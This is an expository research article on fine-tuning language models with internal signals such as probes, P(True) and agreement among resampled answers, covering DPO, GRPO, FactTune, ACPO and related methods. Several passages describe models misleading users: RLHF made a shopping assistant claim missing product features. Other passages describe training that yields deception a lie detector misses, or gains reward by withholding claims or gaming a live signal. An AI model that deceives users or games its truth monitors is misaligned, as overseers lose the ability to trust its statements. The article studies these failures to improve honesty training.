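# Training language models on their own confidence and truth signals

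## How a model's confidence and truth signals are read and turned into rewards

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), choosing one, and repeating. Its answer is only part of the evidence about what it represents as true. The model also assigns probabilities to answers it did not write, can judge an answer when prompted, and turns every question into long lists of numbers, called activations, that another program can read. An internal signal is any measure of what a model represents as true that is drawn from the model itself and not from its stated answer alone. Since 2023, several research groups have trained models on internal signals, hoping to make what a model states match what it represents as true. The model may instead learn to claim less, or to produce falsehoods that the signal does not catch.

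*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a small classifier reading a model's activations ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score from the model's output probabilities. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the improvement averaged 40% in relative terms (57% for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, but only 14% for Llama 3 8B). One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. Gemma gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58. In 1,000 sampled answers, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses", though it did write "Volvo", which also counts as correct. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them. In 9% of the questions, it gave the top rank to a correct answer that the model never wrote in 1,000 samples.

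Pretraining, the stage that fits a model to a large body of text, is part of the explanation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have learned that the misconception exists, but one that imitates people faithfully would also assert it about half the time. Even training text without errors can lead to errors about rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. The paper argues that later training seldom repairs this because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Even a birthday guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being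 right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Training a model to please raters can widen the gap between what it believes and what it claims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects people's judgements of responses, fits a reward model to them, and trains the language model to score well on that reward model. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF for user satisfaction. The share of responses claiming that an item had the feature the shopper wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the product data did not cover the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the data showed that the item lacked it. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the training had mostly made the model's claims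 depend less on its beliefs, rather than confusing it about the facts.

### Four ways to read a signal

The cheapest signal is the probability of the answer's own tokens. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, it is the product

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer measures how likely it is to write that exact string, which is not quite the same as how likely it takes the claim to be true. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" can express the same fact but split the probability between them, and long answers score low because of their length, which taking the geometric mean per token partly corrects. The probabilities below the top choice also carry information. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes models that name Seattle as the capital of Washington while still giving "Olympia"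 a high probability. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B's first choice was right 17.2% of the time, and the right answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. The second figure overstates what the model knows, since five guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one.

Resampling measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, though any one of them alone would have looked like knowledge. Researchers draw perhaps ten or twenty answers, group those that mean the same thing, and take each group's share of the total as the model's confidence in that answer. Grouping by meaning prevents credit for an answer from being split among its different wordings. However, resampling requires many generations per question and cannot catch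 an error that the model repeats. Gemma, for example, would write "BMW" about three times in four, so resampling would assign high confidence to that wrong answer.

A prompt can also show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The probability the model gives to the token "True" (or "Yes") is called P(True). It beat the other output-based scores in every comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, so models can apparently recognise some answers that they rarely produce. But it can fail to distinguish between answers. For the Volvo question, it was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Larger models judge themselves with better-calibrated probabilities, according to a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues cited in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found that P(True) from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B,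 separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on two benchmarks.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property such as truth or deception from activations. The probe in the Volvo example takes the vector $h$ that one layer of the network computes for a question and a candidate answer, and outputs $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and $b$ are fitted to examples labelled right or wrong, so the probe learns whatever separates those labels, which may not be truth. In an early test on Llama-2-7B, Ji, Chen and colleagues (*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, 2024) predicted from the question alone whether the model would make things up, with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 kinds of task. A probe trained on translation and tested on question answering had an accuracy of 37.5%. Orgad,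 Toker and colleagues (*Language Models Know More Than They Show*, 2025) also found that probes carry over between tasks that need similar skills, but not to tasks in general.

The signal a probe picks up may not be specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations on a question to predict whether a different model would answer it correctly. This worked about as well as using the second model's own activations, presumably because the same questions are hard for models of similar size. A model's own activations had an advantage only when the test was restricted to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The advantage was about 5% on factual questions, and there was none on mathematics.

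Confident errors are a problem for all four readings. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the factual errors of Llama-3-8B by how strongly the wrong answer depended on the model's associations with the subject. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is a strongly associated error, since the two names often occur together. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, so 0.5 is guessing. Existing methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on weakly associated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on strongly associated ones. The hidden states seemed to track whether the model was recalling something, true or not. Strongly associated errors were about 16% of all errors in the data but closer to 30% for the most popular subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about. When Cheang and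 colleagues trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it declined 82% of those with weakly associated errors and 33% of those with strongly associated errors.

Deception may be easier to read from a model's activations than error. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding activations to prompt features improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less, but improved predictions of whether a model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The paper's explanation is that refusing is the model's own decision, so the network must encode it, while correctness depends on the outside world, so the network need not encode it. If lying resembles a decision, the same argument applies to it, though refusal in small models is very different from lying in large ones.

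### Measuring how good a signal is

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a signal assigns each answer one of three confidence levels. An error detector flags every answer at or below some level. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged at this cut-off | Right answers flagged at this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
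| 20% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 37.5% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 75% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. This model is somewhat overconfident at the top of its confidence range, where it gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the answers: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09.

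The last two columns are the error detector's true positive rate and false positive rate. With the cut-off at 60%, it catches 30 of the 40 wrong answers (75%) and wrongly flags 20 of the 60 right ones (33.3%). A lie detector is a classifier, usually a probe, that scores how likely a response is to be deceptive. Its true positive rate is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Moving the cut-off to raise the true positive rate usually raises the false positive rate too, and the AUROC summarizes the two rates across all cut-offs. In the table, the AUROC is the share of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,425 pairs and 700 are ties, so the AUROC is 1,775 / 2,400, or 0.74.

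Calibration can change without affecting ranking. Changing the three confidence levels to 97%, 98% and 99% leaves the AUROC at 0.74, because the order is the same, but raises the calibration error to 0.38. Which one matters depends on the training method, because a preference label depends only on the order of two responses, while a reward also depends on the size of the difference.

Real signals look similar to the invented one. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks. They measured confidence from token probabilities where the answer options were fixed, and from the model's judgement of its own answer elsewhere. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. Calibration was worse, with average errors of 0.11 to 0.26, and confidence tended to cluster near zero or one.

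*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much a probe on activations adds to the best predictor the researchers could build without them. That predictor used the prompt, the answer text, token scores and agreement across samples. When two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, the probe alone had an AUROC above 0.91. Adding it to the other predictor, which already scored at least 0.97, raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, it added 0.03 and 0.06. A probe with a high score may therefore mostly be detecting things that are visible in the text. This matters for training because a model can change its text without changing what it represents as true.

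### From signal to reward

In reward training, the policy is the model under training, seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference model's:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

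The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

To see why, let $Z$ be the normalising constant. The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

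In an easier version of the Volvo question, suppose the reference model outputs "BMW" 80% of the time and "Volvo Buses" 20%. The signal gives "BMW" a reward of 0 and "Volvo Buses" a reward of 1, with $\beta = 0.5$. The weights are $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$ and $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$, so the trained model outputs "Volvo Buses" with probability 1.48 / 2.28, or 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is above 99.9%. In general, if one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta r$, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

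That multiplication can also amplify a bad signal. If the reward were the model's own sampling frequency, about 0.76 for "BMW" and nearly 0 for "Volvo Buses", the odds in favour of BMW would grow about 2,000-fold with $\beta = 0.1$. Even a good signal has little effect when the right answer starts out very unlikely. At $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 raises a probability of 1 in 100,000 to only about 7 in 100,000. In practice training might not achieve even that increase, since methods that learn from sampled responses would rarely or never sample the answer.

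Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. They then assume that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The unknown $Z$ cancels in the difference. What remains for a response $y$ is a score $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which compares the probability that the policy gives to $y$ with the probability that the reference model gives to it. The loss for each pair of a preferred and a rejected response is then

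$$-\log \sigma\!\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right).$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The preference labels don't have to come from people. Factuality tuning derives them from internal signals such as agreement among resampled answers, and the SOLiD procedure lets a lie detector influence them. Standard DPO is off-policy because it trains on responses that were written and labelled beforehand, so a new kind of response that the policy picks up during training never gets labelled.

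Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is on-policy. For each prompt, it samples several responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four responses score 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, so GRPO reinforces the first two. If all four score 0.9, the reward doesn't change the policy, even if the responses are false. GRPO limits the size of each update and often includes a KL penalty. Because the signal scores the policy's latest responses, training can correct new misbehaviour as it appears, but the policy also has many chances to produce responses that the signal overrates.

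### Three outcomes, and two places to read the signal

Different changes in behaviour can raise the reward, so a rise alone does not show which one occurred. In honest reporting, the model's stated answers come to match what it represents as true, including its uncertainty. In withholding, errors fall because the model makes fewer claims, hedges or declines to answer. In undetected deception, the model still misleads, but the signal used in training does not flag it.

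Telling honest reporting from withholding requires counting correct claims and abstentions as well as errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Errors fell by 49 percentage points even though correct answers also fell slightly. If o4-mini had skipped 52% of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly, so the newer model seems to decline mainly where it would have been wrong, though the two models may differ in what they know. Declining in this way reports uncertainty and comes close to honest reporting. To tell how close, researchers can make the model answer the questions it declined and see how many it gets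 right, or check whether its confidence on them was low. When a model states its confidence in words or numbers, measuring calibration tests those statements directly.

Measuring undetected deception requires labels that do not come from the training signal. If a lie detector stops flagging responses after training, the model may have stopped lying, or it may be telling only lies that the detector misses. The share of all responses that are deceptive and unflagged distinguishes these cases. It equals the deception rate times one minus the detector's true positive rate. Measuring it requires knowing what facts the model was given, as in the shopping scenarios of Liang and colleagues, where the product data determined what an honest answer would be.

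The risk of evasion also depends on which network supplies the signal. A frozen signal comes from a network that training does not change, such as a saved copy of the starting model that reads the policy's responses. The policy can influence this signal only through the text it writes, but that text may drift away from the data researchers used to fit the probe. Keeping the policy close to the reference model is one way to limit the drift. A live signal comes from the network being trained, so the policy can raise its score by changing its internal workings without making its claims any truer. The clearest example is a reward for the model's own certainty, which the model can earn by becoming more certain of whatever it already says. Training on this reward can collapse.

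Training shifts the signals even without any such incentive. Xie and colleagues argue that GRPO and DPO make models overconfident, but the effects they measured on Qwen3-4B are milder than that suggests. Calibration error fell slightly under both, from 0.163 to 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO, and only DPO lowered the AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785. Fine-tuning on correct answers had a much larger effect, reducing calibration error to 0.034 and raising the AUROC to 0.879. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so these results can't show how a first round of it affects a model's confidence.

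## Factuality tuning from agreement among resampled answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a model's agreement with itself in place of human labels. They wanted to avoid human labelling because a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography, and labelling 505 of them cost one research group about $2,000. They sampled biographies and medical answers, estimated how consistently a model answered questions about each claim, and used DPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters to favour the higher-scoring responses. They called this version FactTune-MC, for model confidence. A parallel version, FactTune-FS, took its labels from FactScore, a program that checks claims against Wikipedia, so comparing the two shows the effect of replacing an outside reference with a model's confidence.

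### How agreement becomes a preference label

For training, Llama-1-7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5, a more capable model from OpenAI, split every response into atomic claims, which state one fact each, and turned each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" has to become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also be answered "basketball," which would make the model look unsure about the cello.

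Llama-1-7B then answered each question 20 times. A simple program grouped the answers that used the same words, and the largest group's share of the 20 became the claim's confidence. A response's score was the average confidence of its claims. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the preferred response, which gave up to 45 pairs per person and 15 per medical question.

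Suppose the model writes two biographies of a chemist called Marta Lind. Lind and all the numbers are invented.

| Biography | Claim | Largest group (of 20) | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Was a chemist | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A | Was Swedish | 19 | 0.95 | Yes |
| A | Was born in 1921 | 6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| A | Was born in Uppsala | 9 | 0.45 | No |
| A | Studied at Lund | 16 | 0.80 | Yes |
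| B | Was a chemist | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | Was Swedish | 19 | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Worked in Stockholm | 15 | 0.75 | No |

Biography A scores 3.50 / 5 = 0.70 and biography B scores 2.70 / 3 = 0.90, so DPO trains the model toward B. Checking them against Wikipedia would instead favor A, which is 80% right, over B, which is 67% right.

Leaving out a claim raises the average whenever the claim's confidence is below that average. Without the birth year and birthplace, A would score 0.92, higher than B, although one of the two missing claims is true. The average also doesn't measure how many true claims a biography contains, so a biography with one safe claim can score higher than one with ten true ones.

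*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) points out a less obvious problem. The confidence is measured for the question, regardless of what the response claimed. If 16 of the 20 answers had named Uppsala University, "studied at Lund" would still get 0.80. So two biographies that differ only in Lind's birthplace lead to the same question and get about the same score, even if one of them is right. The labels therefore can't directly teach a model to replace a wrong answer with the right one. They can teach it to write about matters on which its answers agree, including confident mistakes like Gemma's "BMW" in the earlier example.

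All the confidence scores came from Llama-1-7B before any preference training, so the signal was frozen. Tian and colleagues used Llama-1-7B's confidence even when they trained Llama-2. Using another model's confidence may matter little, since Ashuach and colleagues found that the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar size.

### What the training changed

The tests covered 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. Each cell of this table gives the average number of right claims, the average number of wrong claims, and the share of claims that are right, calculated from those averages. For Llama-1 and Llama-2, the starting point is a model fine-tuned on the sampled responses without preferences.

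| Model and task | Starting point | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 (53%) | 10.59 / 2.94 (78%) | 14.81 / 3.75 (80%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 (63%) | 12.31 / 6.88 (64%) | 10.88 / 4.50 (71%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 (70%) | 11.31 / 2.06 (85%) | 17.06 / 2.00 (90%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 (64%) | 11.41 / 4.80 (70%) | 12.53 / 3.47 (78%) |
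| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.03 / 6.41 (75%) | 20.91 / 4.84 (81%) | 19.94 / 4.06 (83%) |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.63 / 5.50 (64%) | 10.34 / 5.69 (65%) | 9.38 / 5.25 (64%) |

Three of the percentages Tian and colleagues report are higher than their counts imply. The largest gap is for FactTune-FS on Llama-2-Chat's medical answers, where they report 68%.

FactTune-MC reduced wrong claims in four of the six settings. In the other two, both medical, wrong claims rose slightly and correct claims rose somewhat more. FactTune-FS reduced wrong claims in all six and had a higher share of correct claims than FactTune-MC in at least five.

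The paper's abstract reports that error rates fell by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions compared with Llama-2-Chat, but those figures are for FactTune-FS on Llama-2. The same calculation for FactTune-MC gives 39% and 19%. The human evaluation also covered only FactTune-FS. Paid evaluators with the relevant Wikipedia article rated the Llama-1 version's biographies 85% accurate, up from 58%, and its medical answers 84% accurate, up from 66%. This check mattered more for FactTune-FS because FactScore was used both to label its training data and to test it. FactScore was not used to create FactTune-MC's confidence labels, so it tested them independently.

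DoLa, a decoding method, produced some of the improvement without training. It adjusts token probabilities by comparing layers of the network. With DoLa, Llama-2-Chat made an average of 21.00 right and 5.19 wrong claims per biography, nearly the same as with FactTune-MC. DoLa did worse on medical questions, with 8.25 wrong claims per answer.

The labels were also sensitive to details of the scoring. In a comparison with 12 samples per question, biographies were 84% right when GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and 69% right when the program resampled names and other entities in the text. Using GPT-3.5 instead of word matching to decide which answers meant the same thing lowered the figure from 84% to 79%. Tian and colleagues suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both and so changes the ranking of responses that determines the labels.

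### How much of the gain is withholding

Withholding was greatest in Llama-1's biographies, where the average number of claims fell from 25.9 to 13.5. The biographies lost 9.2 wrong claims and 3.2 right ones, leaving 2.9 wrong and 10.6 right. Dropping the same number of claims at random would have left about 6.3 wrong and 7.2 right. Llama-2's biographies changed in the same way but less, with 3.1 fewer wrong claims and 0.9 fewer right ones.

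Llama-2-Chat's biographies stayed about the same length, with 1.9 more correct claims and 1.6 fewer wrong ones, so the model can't have been simply withholding claims. Since the labels don't favour right answers over wrong answers to the same question, the model most likely moved toward facts it knows better. This brings what it states closer to what it represents as true, but doesn't help it report uncertainty. These counts don't show whether its confidence still matched its accuracy after DPO.

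Averaging can't fully explain why FactTune-MC lost correct claims, because FactTune-FS also averages over claims and gained correct ones on both sets of biographies from base models. The difference probably comes from how the two signals treat true claims that the model has only partly learned. FactTune-FS rewards these claims because Wikipedia supports them, while FactTune-MC penalizes them because the resampled answers vary.

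In one published sample, the starting model wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while the FactTune-MC version correctly gave Aden. But in another, the FactTune-MC biography of the director Greta Gerwig wrongly dates the 2017 film *Lady Bird* to 2012 and credits her with the title role, actually played by Natalie Portman, in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

### Scoring the claim instead of the question

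ACPO, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, still labels pairs by agreement alone, but it scores the content of each response. The model writes 30 responses to a question. ACPO treats every sentence as one fact and uses a small embedding model to group sentences with similar meanings across the responses. A sentence adds 1 to its response's score if its group has at least two members, and subtracts 1 otherwise. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the DPO pair. Because ACPO adds up the points instead of averaging them, a response now scores lower if it leaves out a well-supported sentence.

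On biographies, the procedure made both models more accurate, but Llama-3-8B produced more claims and Phi-3-mini produced fewer. Llama-3's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 58.0%, and its average number of claims rose from 61 to 68. Phi-3-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, improved more, from 41.7% to 51.8%, but its average number of claims fell from 88.4 to 67.1. Multiplying accuracy by the average number of claims gives a rough count of right claims, and the rest are wrong. Llama-3 went from about 34 right and 27 wrong to 39 right and 29 wrong, while Phi-3 went from about 37 right and 52 wrong to 35 right and 32 wrong.

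The reason seems to be how often each model's resampled answers agree. Groups below the threshold outnumbered those above it by 3 to 1 for Phi-3 and by 1.8 to 1 for Llama-3. When most sentences subtract a point, shorter responses tend to be preferred. Phi-3's preferred responses were shorter than its rejected ones, while Llama-3's were longer.

To test whether brevity alone would help, Chen and colleagues also trained Phi-3 to prefer its shortest response, regardless of content. The number of claims fell to 10.6 per biography, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 42.8%. This is good evidence that nearly all of the gain from agreement labels comes from the choice of claims to drop, rather than from shortening the text.

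A second round of ACPO, starting from the trained model, raised the average agreement score from 1.27 to 2.30 but lowered accuracy on biographies from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting after 25 passes through the training data. Whatever the cause, the drop makes a rising agreement score weak evidence of progress once training has changed the model that produces the score.

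### Accurate answers that are less useful

Counting claims also doesn't measure whether an answer does what the user asked. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2 70B with 805 varied instructions and GPT-4 as the judge. The baseline was trained with DPO to follow instructions. A model trained only on factuality pairs, similar to those of FactTune-FS, beat that baseline in 40.8% of comparisons. On biographies, it made fewer wrong claims than the baseline (23.9 against 35.0) but also fewer right ones (19.8 against 24.6).

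Factuality training improved the model's answers, but by much less than training for helpfulness did. Before any DPO, the model won only 27.1% of comparisons with the same baseline. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of training as degrading instruction following, which is a stronger claim than their results support. FLAME, their combined method, uses both kinds of pairs and applies the factuality pairs only to instructions that call for facts. It won 51.2% of comparisons and had 25.9 right and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, better than the baseline on both counts. For little-known people, it still avoided errors partly by giving less detail.

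FLAME also supports FactTune's choice to rank responses the model wrote itself. In a trial with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues used biographies written with the help of retrieved documents as the preferred responses. Those biographies were more accurate than the model's own, but training on them lowered its accuracy to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when they used FactScore to choose among its own samples. They think that training the model to prefer facts it doesn't know teaches it to assert things it doesn't know.

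Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that DPO can learn to favor short answers, since the more accurate response in a pair tends to be shorter because it contains fewer false statements. To prevent this, they paired only responses whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 25.7 per answer. Although the new answers were no less detailed, a GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

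In their GRPO experiments, a reward for accuracy alone produced 30.0 supported claims per answer and a 43.5% win rate. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised accuracy to 74.5% and supported claims to 38.3, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true statements barely related to the question. In an early run, it answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. Replacing the reward for supported claims with one for beating the original model's answer gave 68.1% accuracy, 29.0 supported claims and a 54.4% win rate. So answers can become less relevant even when accuracy and the number of correct claims both rise, which was the result that looked best for FactTune. Tian and colleagues checked relevance for medical answers, but not for biographies, after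 finding that nearly every claim was about the right person.

### Where the labels come from now

Later work has mostly kept the claim-by-claim scoring but stopped using self-agreement as the label. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them with web searches. Self-agreement was attractive partly because it took fewer resources, but that advantage has shrunk because the paper's faster version of VeriScore checks a response in under 5 seconds, down from about 2 minutes. ACPO still takes less compute, and it suits private data or subjects with no good reference text.

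*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to mark each response in an existing preference dataset as factual or not. The method swaps the labels when the preferred response is the less factual one, and gives extra weight to pairs that differ in factuality. The share of Qwen3-8B's responses with noticeable errors fell from 42.4% to 8.4% with this method, and to 30.2% with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its mistakes, although its grades correlated well with human ones in a sample (r = 0.8).

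Other recent methods change the formula so that making fewer claims no longer earns a higher score by itself. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives each claim 1 point if VeriScore finds it true and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, true or false. A claim with probability $p$ of being true therefore adds $p - 0.6$ on average, so including it raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.6. In the Marta Lind example, biography A would get 4 − 3 = 1.0 and B would get 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so A would be preferred, whereas average confidence preferred B. But if the confidences replaced the truth labels, B would still win, by 0.9 to 0.5, because changing the formula does not correct confidences that are wrong about particular claims.

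In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample eight responses per question from the starting model to find claims it can already make, keep those that Wikipedia supports, and reward the policy for covering them. A separate reward model, trained on claims checked in the same way, scores the truth of the policy's other claims. On a benchmark of questions drawn from Wikipedia, training Qwen2.5-14B with the truth reward alone raised precision, the share of claims with support, from 0.435 to 0.724, but lowered recall, which measures supported claims against a target number, from 0.661 to 0.369. Training with both rewards improved both measures over the starting model, with precision at 0.552 and recall at 0.681.

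Models that decline to answer do particularly badly on scores that count coverage. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared methods on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 before training and 30.2 after training to abstain. Their method uses VeriScore labels to train the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or not, and to build its answer from the reliable steps. The model trained this way scored 69.1, and 70.6 after further training with a stronger model as the teacher.

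Some of this work still uses a model's own confidence, but combines it with other signals. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepare training examples by deleting the claims that the model itself rates least likely to be true, and use FactScore to decide when to stop. Their method lets the user request a level of accuracy, and the model says less to meet it. When the request was for biographies with no errors, training raised the share that complied from 0% to 23.6%. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) rewards individual reasoning steps during GRPO based on agreement among sampled solutions, and weights each solution used for comparison according to its outcome reward. ACPO appears to be the latest of these methods to label long-form preference pairs by agreement alone.

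## Factuality tuning from the model's own true-or-false judgements

Agreement among resampled answers shows how consistently a model answers a question, but not whether a particular claim matches its usual answer. Asking the model to judge the claim avoids that problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, used such judgements as preference labels for 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 and Llama-2 models. They argued that a model can often identify errors in its own answers, so its judgements should reflect its knowledge better than its samples do.

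Their results support a narrower conclusion. On biographies, the model's unaided judgements worked about as well as agreement. The clear improvement came only after they trained the judge on answers checked against reference answers.

### From a judgement to a preference label

The prompt tells the model to evaluate a proposed answer from its internal knowledge. It contains a few worked examples, the question, the proposed answer and two options, "A. True" and "B. False". The score p(True) is the probability that the model gives to "A". For a biography, GPT-3.5 splits the text into claims $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and writes a question $q_i$ for each, as in FactTune-MC. The biography's score is the average:

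$$\text{Avg-}p(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\text{True} \mid q_i, c_i).$$

Because the judge is given the claim, two biographies of Marta Lind that differ only in her birthplace can now get different scores. If the model gave 0.75 to the right town and 0.35 to Uppsala, and each biography had five claims, their average scores would differ by 0.08. Averaging still rewards leaving out doubtful claims.

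The starting model wrote 30 responses to each prompt. The preferred responses were the top 30% by score for Llama-1 and the top 50% for Llama-2, and each was paired with every remaining response. This gave up to 189 DPO pairs per prompt for Llama-1 and 225 for Llama-2, but there were only 50 biography prompts and 41 TruthfulQA questions. The judge, and therefore the training signal, stayed fixed during DPO.

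### Training the judge on reference answers

The raw judgements were overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, answers were right less often than Llama-2's p(True) implied. Zhang and colleagues don't establish why. One likely reason is that pretraining trains a model to predict text, not to match its probability of "True" to how often its own answers are right. Whatever makes a model likely to generate a wrong answer may also raise that answer's p(True), as may have happened when Gemma gave "BMW Group" a p(True) of 0.98.

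The remedy, Self-Knowledge Tuning, used 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a collection of tests meant to be hard for language models. The model answered each prompt 30 times. Another language model, DeBERTa, compared every answer with a reference answer and accepted it if each implied the other. Training then favoured "A" for accepted answers and "B" for the others. The training set kept duplicate answers, so it had 2,470,860 examples (82,362 prompts × 30 answers), and each distinct answer counted as often as the model gave it.

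If $r_+$ is the right letter and $r_-$ the wrong one, the loss for a question $q$ and answer $a$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(r_+ \mid q,a) - \log \pi(r_- \mid q,a)\big) = -\log \frac{\pi(r_+ \mid q,a)}{\pi(r_+ \mid q,a) + \pi(r_- \mid q,a)}.$$

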